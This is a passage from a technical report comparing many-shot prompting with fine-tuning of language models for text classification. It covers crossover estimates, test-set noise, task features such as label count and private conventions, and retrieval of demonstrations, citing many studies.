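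Most of the prompts contained only examples, with no instructions. A bank would describe its task and list its labels, which could raise the scores for in-context learning. On a second set of 11 language tasks, with at most 100 examples each, the 9B and 27B models did about equally well with in-context learning and fine-tuning.

### The number at which tuning overtakes prompting

The error rate of a classifier often falls as a power of the number of examples, at least over the range that researchers measure. Suppose that the prompted model's error rate with n examples is a·n^(−α) and the tuned model's is b·n^(−β). The two are equal when

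n* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

Here b/a measures prompting's head start and β − α measures how much faster tuning improves. As an invented example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, doubling the number of examples removes 13% of the prompted model's errors and 29% of the tuned model's. Tuning then catches up at about 100 examples if b/a is 4, and at 1,024 if b/a is 8. Because doubling the head start means tuning needs about ten times as many examples to catch up, modest differences in task, model or training settings can greatly change that number.

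Some evidence supports the assumption that prompting improves more slowly than training as examples are added. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared prompted language models with ordinary statistical models on 18 tabular datasets. On 15 of them, adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy more slowly than adding training examples did. The prompted models improved when given five examples instead of none, but further examples helped little.

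Tuning catches up sooner if the prompted model stops improving. With a = 0.4 and b = 3.2, the two curves above cross at 1,024 examples and 90% accuracy. If the prompted model levelled off at 88%, about where the long-window Llama ended up on Banking-77, tuning would catch up at about 710 examples.

A tuned model can be more accurate than a prompted model that has all the same examples in its prompt. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. When the examples fit in the prompt and the model's stored processing retains them, tuning can add at most the information that the prompted model stores but fails to use. A tuned model's lead therefore sets a minimum on how much information the prompted model leaves unused. The result assumes that the examples and the new messages are independent draws from one task, and it is stated in terms of information, so it does not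 translate directly into points of accuracy.

When all of a bank's examples fit in the context window, the gap between tuning and prompting comes from the model's imperfect use of the prompt, and better models may reduce it. When the bank has more examples than fit, tuning also gains from the examples left out of the prompt, and a better model with the same window would not remove that advantage.

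The same paper shows that a small adapter, such as the matrices that LoRA trains, may never catch up with prompting however much data it is trained on, because it can store only a limited amount of information. This limit is unlikely to explain why LoRA lagged in the Llama tests, since an adapter for a model of that size normally contains millions of parameters. A more likely cause is that the training settings did not suit every dataset.

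### How soon prompted models level off

The long-window Llama needed between 75 and 1,000 demonstrations to come close to its best score. Stronger models may need fewer, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early on Clinic-150. Bertsch and colleagues tuned neither model, so the flat curves don't show the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning, and they ran each number of demonstrations only once. A tuned Sonnet might have reached the same accuracy or a much higher one. Intent classification is also fairly easy for such models, which leaves less room for either method to improve.

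The pattern is similar on harder tasks. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out altered rules of mathematics from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then stopped improving. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 did better with many examples than with few on eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but not on a set of academic benchmarks.

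Small open models can also get worse with more examples in the prompt. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of four such models rose and then fell, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. Prompting with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data while prompting declined. Fine-tuning therefore overtook prompting only above 5,000 examples, about a hundred times as many as in the Gemma tests.

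In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models 0 to 8 examples from AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes, and tested each model on 200 articles. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the six example counts.

| Model | No examples | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite (closed) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
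| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The two closed models improved a little with more examples. Two of the open models did best with no examples, and Llama 3.1 8B did well with two examples but much worse with eight.

Some of this drop may come from how the researchers extracted labels from the answers. Llama 3.3 70B tended to give explanations instead of only a label, and the first extraction program missed most of its labels. With five examples, the model scored 0.26 with that program and 0.79 with a corrected one. The corrected program accepts the first class name in an answer, so it could still misread an explanation that mentions business before giving "World" as the label, and part of the remaining drop may also be an artefact. The examples were also sorted by class in every prompt,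 which can lower accuracy. A bank whose results fall as it adds examples should read some raw answers before blaming the examples.

### What 200 test messages can show

A score on a test set is an estimate. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, its score on n messages has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.1 points for 200 messages and 1.9 points for 250. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 90% on 250 messages is compatible with a true accuracy between about 86% and 94%.

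Comparing two classifiers on the same messages is more precise, because messages that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If d is the share of messages that exactly one of them gets right, and Δ is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference over n messages is √((d − Δ²)/n). With d = 10% and n = 250, this is about 2 points, so a gap has to be about 4 points before it clearly differs from zero. Averaging over ten random draws of demonstrations, as Bertsch and colleagues did, reduces the noise from the choice of demonstrations, but not from the choice of test messages, because all ten draws are tested on the same 250 messages.

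Chance cannot explain gains of 36.8 or 50.8 points from adding demonstrations. The Gemma gaps at 150 examples are also too large to be chance, since they are 8 to 13 points and each average has a margin of about 2. At 30 examples, prompting's lead is clear for the 2B and 9B models, but its 2-point lead for the 27B model is within the margin. LoRA's 2-point lead over prompting at 30 examples is also within the margin.

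On AG News, Llama 3.1 8B's jump and Llama 3.3 70B's fall are far too large to be chance. The gains of the two closed models, 3.6 points for Gemini (p = 0.23) and 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.12), could plausibly have arisen by chance. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that a study would need at least 700 test articles to detect gains of 4 or 5 points reliably, so their result for these models is compatible with either no benefit from examples or a useful one.

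The crossing point is even harder to measure, because the two methods have almost the same accuracy near it. The invented curves above cross at 1,024 examples, but they are no more than about 3 points apart anywhere between 512 and 10,000. With 250 test messages, a study could not tell which method was ahead anywhere in that range. With Banking-77's full test set of 3,080 messages, it could place the crossing point between about 750 and 1,600, if the two classifiers again differed on 10% of messages. The Llama results therefore don't support an estimate much more precise than "several thousand examples".

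A small test set can also make accuracy appear to level off when it is still rising. If a model gained 2 percentage points between 1,000 and 3,000 demonstrations, its accuracy would look flat on 250 test messages, but it would make 20,000 fewer errors on a million customer messages.

### Closed models tuned through their providers

All the gaps so far were measured on open models. Some closed models could also be tuned through a provider's service, which allows a direct comparison, and vendors have published their own figures. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) reports that tuning raised accuracy at moderating internet forum comments from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut tokens per query by 85%.

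That is a same-model gap of 18.1 points, the largest in this section, reported by a company that was promoting the service. The main text of the announcement does not describe the prompt behind the 81.5% or give the number of training examples or the test size. Tuning cut the tokens per query by 85%, however, so the untuned model's queries were almost seven times as long. If a tuned query took 150 tokens, for instance, the untuned model's took 1,000. The extra 850 tokens would hold a page of instructions or about 30 short demonstrations, but not hundreds. The 18.1 points are therefore best read as tuning's lead over a fairly short prompt, and probably overstate its lead over a long one.

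Independent tests show smaller gains from fine-tuning. Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI on 100 examples from a patients' forum to mark the words that named drugs, side effects, diseases and symptoms. The tuned model reached an F1 of 0.871. With the same long prompt and five full examples, the untuned model scored 0.787. A shorter, simpler prompt raised that to 0.831, closing about half the gap. Baroian did not tune the model with the simpler prompt, which might have widened the gap again. The untuned model also had only 5 examples, against 100 for tuning, and marking words in a text is a different task from choosing one label for it.

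Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, came closer to an even comparison. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether students' short answers showed understanding of particular concepts. They tuned it on 148 examples from many lessons, then tested it on three unseen lessons. Both the tuned and untuned models got graded answers from the test lesson as demonstrations, so tuning was meant to make the model use demonstrations better.

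After tuning, F1 rose from 0.681 to 0.735, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.9%. The fall in accuracy is within the sampling error, because the study's 17,820 prompts covered only 220 different answers. When the untuned model credited a student with a concept, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 55% of the cases that deserved credit. After tuning, both figures were about 75%. A prompt that told the untuned model to be more lenient might have had a similar effect.

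Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had experts label how innovative software updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were, then tested how well language models reproduced the labels. Few-shot examples improved untuned models only slightly. Tuning gave the best results, and tuned GPT models did well even with few training examples. Because the labels reflect expert judgement, they are private conventions of the kind a bank has.

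The closed-model study with the most material in its prompts found the opposite. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a whole dataset with putting all or a large part of the dataset in the prompt. The data were invented facts, and the model was tested on what followed from them. In one case, it learned descriptions of fictional celebrities and then had to name the celebrity from the description. It was almost always right with the data in the prompt, but after tuning it was almost always wrong because it tended to give names it had seen as answers in training.

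Sorting messages is less demanding in this respect, because new messages look much like the labelled ones and the model doesn't have to reverse facts. The finding matters more for written guidance, so if a bank has a document that defines its intents, it probably belongs in the prompt rather than the training data.

A test of a provider-tuned model also measures how well the provider's tuning service works. *FineTuneBench* (2024) used Google's and OpenAI's tuning services to teach models new facts. After 30 passes through the data, the Gemini models could repeat at most 5.0% of the facts they were trained on, and OpenAI's models did better on every task. A small gap between prompting and fine-tuning on a closed model may therefore mean that prompting works well or that the tuning service works poorly.

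None of these studies compared an untuned closed model, given hundreds of labelled messages in its prompt, with a tuned version of the same model. This test would be cheap on a model that customers can tune. At the prices given earlier for Gemini 3.8 Flash, tuning on the Banking-77 training set would cost about $14. Classifying all 3,080 test messages would cost about $6 with 500 cached demonstrations in the prompt and about $127 with all 10,003, plus small charges for storage, the messages and the answers. A bank that prefers a model it cannot tune could run the test on a tunable model with its own labelled messages, and use the result as a rough guide to what it gives up by not tuning.

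## How the gap changes with the task

With the same model and the same number of examples, prompting can match fine-tuning on one task and fall far behind on another. Five features of a task account for much of the difference: the number of classes, the length of the inputs, whether the label names are meaningful, whether the labels follow a private convention, and whether a correct answer requires several steps of reasoning.

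Four cases combine these features differently. A shop sorts product reviews into positive and negative. The bank sorts messages into its 77 intents. An insurer files letters under internal codes such as "A7", and the letters already on file are the only record of what the codes mean. A company's lawyers mark contract clauses as acceptable or unacceptable under an in-house rule. (The shop, the insurer and the company are invented.)

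| Case | Classes | Input | Do the label names help? | Who decided the boundaries? | Reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 2 | A few sentences | Yes | Ordinary usage | Little |
| Bank intents | 77 | One line | Partly | The bank | Little |
| Codes such as "A7" | Dozens | A page | No | The insurer | Little |
| Contract clauses | 2 | A paragraph or more | Hardly | The lawyers | Several steps |

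### Two classes or many

Most language models can judge sentiment without examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on eight public tasks with up to eight examples in the prompt. On the film reviews of SST-2, the model scored 90.4% with no examples and 92.5% with eight, which leaves at most 7.5 points for any other method to gain.

A task with only two classes can still be hard. On QQP, the question-matching task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.6% without demonstrations, which is worse than guessing, and 78.4% with eight. Demonstrations helped most where the model did poorly without them.

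Bornschein and colleagues found almost no gap on 11 language tasks, most of which have two or three classes. The prompted Gemma 2 27B averaged 82.5% and the tuned one 82.6%. Tuning did much better on their BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but some of the contrast between the two sets probably comes from the amount of data, because the 11 language tasks had fewer examples.

Based on this evidence, the gap for the shop should be close to zero, with a few dozen demonstrations at most. The evidence does not cover a shop with 50,000 labelled reviews, which might gain a point or two from fine-tuning on all of them.

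*Seeing the Unseen*, the 2026 study of illicit advertising, shows the effect of extra classes more directly, because its two tasks use the same kind of text. Both use search results and Twitter posts, most of them in Chinese, that advertise things such as drugs, gambling or forged documents. In the first task, a model decides whether a text is illicit or benign. In the second, it chooses among 12 illicit categories and a benign one. The researchers gave small open models up to 128 randomly chosen demonstrations and averaged the results over ten draws. Most models' F1 levelled off at 16 to 32 demonstrations in the two-class task but was still rising at 128 in the 13-class task.

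Part of the reason is coverage. If the classes are equally common, k random demonstrations leave out an average of

C · (1 − 1/C)^k

of the C classes. With 13 classes, 16 demonstrations miss between three and four classes and 32 miss one. With 128, every class is almost certain to appear, so coverage cannot explain why the scores were still rising. The model also has to learn where classes meet. Two classes have one boundary, while 13 classes have 78 possible pairs to tell apart and 77 classes have 2,926. Most of those pairs are easy, but a scheme like the bank's has many hard ones.

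*Seeing the Unseen* also compares prompting with LoRA on one base model, Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy on the two-class task. For LoRA, it shows the best result from one, two or three passes through the data.

| Method | Examples used for tuning or shown in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 280 | 83.1 |
| LoRA | 1,120 | 91.3 |
| LoRA | 4,480 | 95.2 |
| Demonstrations | 128 | 94.1 |
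| Demonstrations | 200 | 94.4 |

In the study, a prompt with 200 demonstrations chosen for each text comes within a point of LoRA tuned on all 4,480 labelled examples, a difference too small to be reliable on a test set of 1,120 texts. The researchers conclude that prompting needs 22 times fewer labelled examples. But a search program picked the 200 most similar examples for each text, probably from the full training set, so the prompted classifier needed just as many labels.

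On the 13-class task, 64 such demonstrations beat LoRA trained on all 5,200 examples, which seems to contradict the idea that many classes favour tuning. LoRA may have been trained too briefly. In the two-class runs with 280 examples, its accuracy rose from 62% after one pass to 67% after two and 83% after the third and final pass. By comparison, Bertsch and colleagues trained for 30 passes. But with all 4,480 examples, accuracy fell by 3.6 points between the second and third passes, so longer training does not always help.

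More classes also make tuning harder, because a tuned model has to learn the same boundaries between classes. On Clinic-150, which has 151 classes, tuned Llama models never overtook prompted ones at equal data. A large label space therefore raises the number of examples both methods need, but the evidence does not show that it widens the gap by itself. Judging by the earlier curves, prompting should lead on the bank's 77 intents until there are hundreds or thousands of examples. Full tuning should then move a few points ahead, perhaps by less in the strongest closed models.

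### Long inputs and images

Long inputs favour fine-tuning because fewer examples fit in a prompt. If accuracy is still rising when the prompt is full, the remaining examples can help only the fine-tuned model. The effect of length is less clear when all the examples fit, because the studies that use longer inputs also change the task.

Images are a useful test of long demonstrations. In the two small open models tested in *Instruction Distillation* (Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury, 2026), one example image takes about 550 tokens, 20 times as many as a Banking-77 message. A query with five example images takes about 3,400 tokens.

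To address this, they have the model write a short note on each training image in advance. The note, about 95 tokens long, describes what the class looks like, what distinguishes it from similar classes, and which mistake is likely and how to avoid it. For each new image, the program finds the most similar training images and puts their notes in the prompt instead of the pictures.

About 1,500 tokens per query leaves room for one or two example images or at least five notes on individual images. With that budget, Gemma 3 4B averaged 56.3% across seven datasets when given example images and about 75% when given notes or a mixture of the two. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained about 7 points. Notes on individual images also beat a single description per class. On photographs of pet breeds, five notes gave 82.8%, compared with 69.7% for class descriptions.

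An insurer with page-long letters could try the same thing, replacing each letter with two sentences on why it got its code. Jindal and colleagues tested only images, so how much a note on a letter would lose is uncertain. The notes would also contain any mistake the model makes about why staff chose a code.

An older paper, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024), has the only test that gave closed models a large number of labelled images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received up to almost 2,000 examples on 14 datasets, including medical and satellite images. On every dataset, results were substantially better with large numbers of examples than with fewer than 100. On many of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved by about the same amount with each doubling of the examples, up to the largest number tested.

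This suggests that performance levels off later on image tasks than on intent classification, perhaps because label names help less with an X-ray than with a customer's message. The result measures the gain from demonstrations, not the gap to a tuned model. Jindal and colleagues used at most 25 examples per query and models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so their study cannot show whether the 2024 curves hold for the closed models of 2026.

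### Labels without meaning

A label name like card_arrival gives a model most of the class definition, but with a code like "A7" the demonstrations have to supply both the meaning of the class and its boundaries.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* measures how much meaningful labels help small base models (3 to 4 billion weights, not trained to follow instructions). The models sorted words into two categories, such as animals and food, after 12 demonstrations of each. With the labels "animal" and "food", about half of the model's preference for the right answer came from the labels and half from the demonstrations. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", only the half from the demonstrations remained.

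In a two-class task, more demonstrations can make up for labels that carry no meaning. When *Seeing the Unseen* replaced "benign" and "illicit" with 0 and 1 or with A and B, Mistral 7B did worse with fewer than 16 demonstrations but as well, and sometimes slightly better, with 32. When the 32 demonstrations had no labels, the model did worse than with no demonstrations at all, and called 42% of benign texts illicit instead of 8%. In the 13-class task, meaningful names gave much better results than arbitrary ones at every number of demonstrations.

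*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found the same order in older models, which learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual labels.

Tuning depends less on label names, which hardly helped Bertsch and colleagues' tuned classifier once it had many examples. Replacing the names with meaningless codes should therefore widen the gap, because it hurts prompting far more than it hurts tuning on thousands of examples. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which prompted and tuned the same model on both meaningful and coded versions of a task.

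Descriptive names remove most of the problem. If the insurer's prompt calls A7 "water damage, tenant liable", a program can convert the name back to the code after the model answers. Someone first has to read enough of the filed letters to work out what A7 means. A strong model could propose names from a sample of letters, and staff could check them.

### Languages that no model has seen

A model may have seen public datasets during training, which can inflate the results of prompting, fine-tuning or both. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by teaching models artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that a grammar generates at random, so no model has seen it in training and the researchers know exactly which strings belong to it. The models also need no instructions, whose wording might favor one method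 over the other.

The researchers built six languages from two grammars and three sets of symbols: digits, Latin letters, and tokens that models have barely seen in training. In one of the grammars, the symbol 9 appears only as the start of the sequence 9 8 7, so a valid string can contain 6 5 9 8 7 3 1 but not 6 5 9 8 3 1. They taught the languages to 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using up to 1,024 strings. Fine-tuning trained every weight on the strings for up to 50 passes, while in-context learning put as many of the same strings in the prompt as fitted.

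Ghosh and colleagues made invalid strings by changing valid ones in a single place. They scored both methods by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

Every model tuned on enough strings, such as 512, scored above 0.99. Scores for prompted models varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5. When both methods used the same strings, tuning did better in most models of about 7 billion parameters, and its lead grew with more strings, but prompting came close in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

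Replacing digits with rarely seen tokens, while keeping the grammar the same, hurt prompting badly but had little effect on tuning. An insurer's codes may split into similarly rare tokens ("XQ-7741" is more likely to do so than "A7"), which is another reason to put ordinary words in the prompt.

Tuning lost its lead over prompting when the language changed. The models learned one language and were then tested on five others whose rules were progressively further from it. Tuned and prompted models did equally well on these, and both scored well only on the closest language. Tuning has the advantage for an organisation that sorts the same kind of letter year after year, but that advantage may vanish if a new product brings in letters unlike any on file.

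These results show that prompting falls behind fine-tuning when a model must learn a pattern entirely from examples. They are a weak guide to the size of the gap in a closed model, because Ghosh and colleagues tested only base models with at most 13 billion weights, and because recognising valid strings is a different task from choosing a label. The researchers expect larger models to improve at both methods, so that fine-tuning keeps its lead, but they did not test this.

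### Private conventions

Some labels have familiar names but follow a rule that the organisation made up. Researchers often test an extreme version of this by swapping the labels in the demonstrations, so that every positive review is marked negative. A model that learns only from the demonstrations should swap its answers too.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that when the labels in the demonstrations were swapped, small models mostly kept their usual answers, GPT-3 models dropped to guessing, and larger models followed the swapped labels. Krishna Kumar confirms that models with 1 to 12 billion weights have trouble following swapped labels. With eight swapped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B followed the swapped labels on 52.6% of film reviews, about the rate expected from guessing. Kumar's main result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative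 because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible.

Tuning works better than prompting when a task's labels are swapped. Bornschein and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in a task where the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Gemma 2 27B did very poorly when prompted and much better when tuned. Adding a sentence that explained the swap improved the tuned model's results further.

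Real labelling conventions usually settle cases that a label's name leaves unclear, and seldom reverse the label. Demonstrations can quickly teach a model how to label the unclear cases. In another test in *Seeing the Unseen*, Mistral 7B labelled texts from a single illicit category. The table shows the share it correctly called illicit without demonstrations, with 64 demonstrations that left out the category, and with 64 that included a few examples of it.

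| Category | No demonstrations (%) | Category left out (%) | Category included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1 | 95.5 | 94.6 |
| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 |

Examples of other offences taught the model most of what it needed for fraud. They were almost no help with surrogacy, which is legal in some countries, so counting it as illicit is a decision of the people who labelled the data. A few examples of surrogacy raised the score by 22 points. (Every text in this test is illicit, so a model that calls more texts illicit automatically scores higher. With demonstrations that included benign examples, the share of benign texts the model got right was a little lower than with none.)

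Large models can also use demonstrations to overcome a strong expectation. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs. Asked to count the legs, a model often answers two, because that is how many peacocks have. With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights gained much less. The demonstrations only had to teach the model to rely on what it saw, not how to count, and the study found that they help less when the underlying skill is weak.

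A private convention should therefore widen the gap most when it contradicts the usual meaning of a label and the model is small. A few demonstrations near the boundary may be enough for a strong closed model if the convention only fills in a detail. No test here compares fine-tuning with prompting on such a convention for a current closed model.

### Several steps of reasoning

Prompting can fail almost completely when the answer depends on a calculation that similar examples do not reveal. Bornschein and colleagues tested this with strings of 20 zeros and ones, where the model has to output after each digit whether the running count is even or odd. Prompted with 300 examples, Gemma 2 27B got fewer than 2% of the strings entirely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right. Similar strings don't help because changing one digit changes every later answer. The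 prompts contained no instructions, and a current reasoning model that knew the rule would probably have little trouble with the task.

Chung and colleagues tried to teach the steps themselves by putting worked solutions in the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on school geometry problems and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about long detective stories. Qwen3-14B is an open reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and GPT-5.2 is a closed one.

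| Model | Task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Geometry | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | DetectiveQA | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

The benefit of adding demonstrations depends on the model and the task. On geometry, Qwen3-14B's whole gain came between 64 and 128 demonstrations, and GPT-5.2 did not improve at all. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B scored only 65.76% when given 128 geometry demonstrations. Models that do not reason at length gave unstable results, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes got worse with more demonstrations.

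To test whether the worked steps mattered, Chung and colleagues replaced every solution with the one from the first demonstration but kept all the questions and final answers. Qwen3-14B's accuracy still rose to 70.56% with 128 demonstrations. The correct steps therefore added 2.5 points, or 12 of the 479 test problems, and only half as much for Qwen3-8B. This is weaker evidence that models learn procedures from demonstrations than the researchers suggest.

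Order also mattered more for reasoning demonstrations. When the researchers shuffled worked solutions, scores varied more with 128 demonstrations than with 16, whereas on classification tasks order mattered less as demonstrations were added. Arranging the solutions so that each leads gradually to the next raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by 5.4 points with 64 demonstrations, but only 0.2 with 128.

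Little of this applies to the shop or the bank. In the same study, accuracy on Banking-77 rose steadily with more demonstrations, and the most similar examples worked best. On the reasoning tasks, similar examples did worse than dissimilar ones, because two problems can look alike but need different methods. The study did not fine-tune any models, so it does not measure the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

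Asking a model to reason may lower accuracy on labels that need few steps. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested GPT-5 models and Claude Opus 4.6 on two classification datasets, and prompts that asked for brief reasoning usually scored lower than prompts with neither reasoning nor examples. Some of the loss may come from formatting, since answers the scoring program could not read counted as wrong. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found a similar effect in tasks on the individual characters of a text. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.886 with its reasoning mode on and 0.952 with it off.

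The measured gain from reasoning depends on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 2.7 points from reasoning when they only asked for a direct answer in the baseline, and 16.0 points when they forced one. Customers often cannot choose direct answers anyway, because they can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models.

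### Contract clauses under an in-house rule

Suppose, as an invented example, that the lawyers require a cap on damages to be at least twelve months' fees, or twenty-four if the contract covers personal data. A clause limits damages to the fees paid in the last three quarters. To label it, the model has to find the cap, convert three quarters into nine months, check whether the contract covers personal data, and compare the cap with the required minimum.

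Similar examples can mislead here, because a clause with a five-quarter cap looks almost identical to the clause being classified and may have the opposite label. Coverage is a minor concern with only two classes, but a prompt would need examples on both sides of each threshold, with and without personal data. Even then, the model would have to infer the thresholds of twelve and twenty-four from the labels.

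*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models are poor at that inference. The researchers gave 16 models a few examples of a hidden rule, such as a transformation of a list of numbers, on nine datasets. Answering directly beat reasoning step by step by 5.1 points on average, and the lead grew with more examples on the two datasets where the researchers varied the number. In a separate test on two of the nine datasets, the models were worse at working out a rule from examples than at applying a rule they were given.

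The lawyers should therefore write the rule into the prompt and use demonstrations for what the rule leaves unclear, such as what counts as personal data. Adding a line of reasoning to each demonstration makes it longer but shows how the lawyers apply the rule. The geometry results give some reason to expect the added reasoning to help a reasoning model, and good reason to test the demonstrations in several orders.

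The existing legal benchmarks can't replace such a test. *ContractEval* (2025) measures how well 19 models find clauses in 41 standard categories from a public dataset, which is only the first step of the lawyers' task. *LAMUS* (2026) comes closer by testing how well models classify sentences from US court decisions by their role in the argument. On this task, a few demonstrations usually lowered accuracy, and fine-tuning gave the best results. But its models include Llama 3 8B, which is far weaker than the closed models a company would use, and its prompts held few examples.

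Neither benchmark predicts whether tuning would beat a closed model that has the rule in its prompt. Tuning may even be a disadvantage on this task, because if the company follows Google Cloud's advice to minimise reasoning after supervised tuning, the tuned model might have to judge the three-quarter cap without first working out that it comes to nine months.

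## Using more labelled data than one prompt holds

The whole Banking-77 training set fits into one prompt, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, including it adds about 22 cents to the cost of every message. An organisation with 10,000 loan files of 2,000 tokens each can fit fewer than 5% of them. In either case, the user can still use the remaining labels without changing the model's weights, by picking different demonstrations for each input, spreading demonstrations over several prompts, using the model's outputs on labelled examples as a lookup table, or having a model condense the labelled data into written rules.

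### Retrieving similar examples

Retrieval of demonstrations means searching before each call for the labelled messages most similar to the new one, perhaps 20 or 100, and putting only those into the prompt. The search can run on the bank's own machines.

BM25 is the standard way to search by shared words. It scores a labelled message d against the new message q as

score(q, d) = Σ_{t ∈ q} idf(t) · f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L))

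where f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b limit the effect of repeated words and long texts. The weight idf(t) is roughly the logarithm of the number of labelled messages divided by the number that contain t. In one-line messages, words rarely repeat, so the score is close to the sum of the weights of the shared words. If "card" occurs in 3,000 of 10,000 messages and "waiting" in 100, a shared "card" adds about 1.2 and a shared "waiting" about 4.6.

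Embedding search can match "Where has my plastic got to?" with "I am still waiting on my card?", which BM25 cannot do because the only word they share is "my". A small language model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program then ranks the labelled messages by the cosine of the angle between the new message's vector u and each labelled message's vector v, which is u·v / (|u||v|). The bank has to compute the vectors of its labelled messages only once.

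*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) is the early result on tasks with many classes. At the time, a prompt could not hold an example of every class along with enough detail to tell the classes apart. The paper used an embedding model with 110 million weights to pick the closest examples from a pool of 5 or 10 per class, so the prompt included only the labels likely to apply. The language model wrote its answer freely, and the embedding model matched it to the closest valid label. This also works with a closed model whose output the customer cannot restrict.

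The table gives accuracy in per cent. HWU64 consists of requests to a household assistant. DeBERTa is a smaller language model, which the researchers tuned by training small added layers on the same pool.

| Method | Banking-77, 5 per class | Banking-77, 10 per class | HWU64, 10 per class | Clinic-150, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the single closest example | 78.4 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
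| DeBERTa, tuned | 81.5 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 retrieved examples | 86.4 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, 4,096-token prompt filled with retrieved examples | 89.0 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

The prompted 70B model beat the tuned DeBERTa in every column. Its lead on Banking-77 fell from 7.5 points to 3.7 when the pool doubled, as one would expect if tuning gains more from extra labels. The first row is a baseline for judging what the language model adds. Copying the label of the closest of 770 labelled messages gets 85% of Banking-77 right.

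Milios and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps only by shortening the list of labels. When they replaced the retrieved examples with others from the same classes, accuracy fell on HWU64, so the similarity of the examples matters too. The swap made almost no difference on GoEmotions, where the model names the emotion in a Reddit comment. Comments labelled "neutral" were particularly difficult in that dataset. "Neutral" was among the three most common labels in the retrieved set for only 9% of them, because neutral comments can be about anything and need not resemble each other. A bank with a class called "other" can expect the same problem, and could add a few examples of that class to every prompt.

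More elaborate selection of examples seems to add little. In *Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, Milios (2024) tried limiting the number of classes in the prompt, removing near-duplicates and balancing the classes, and reports that these mostly failed.

### How much retrieval adds to a long prompt

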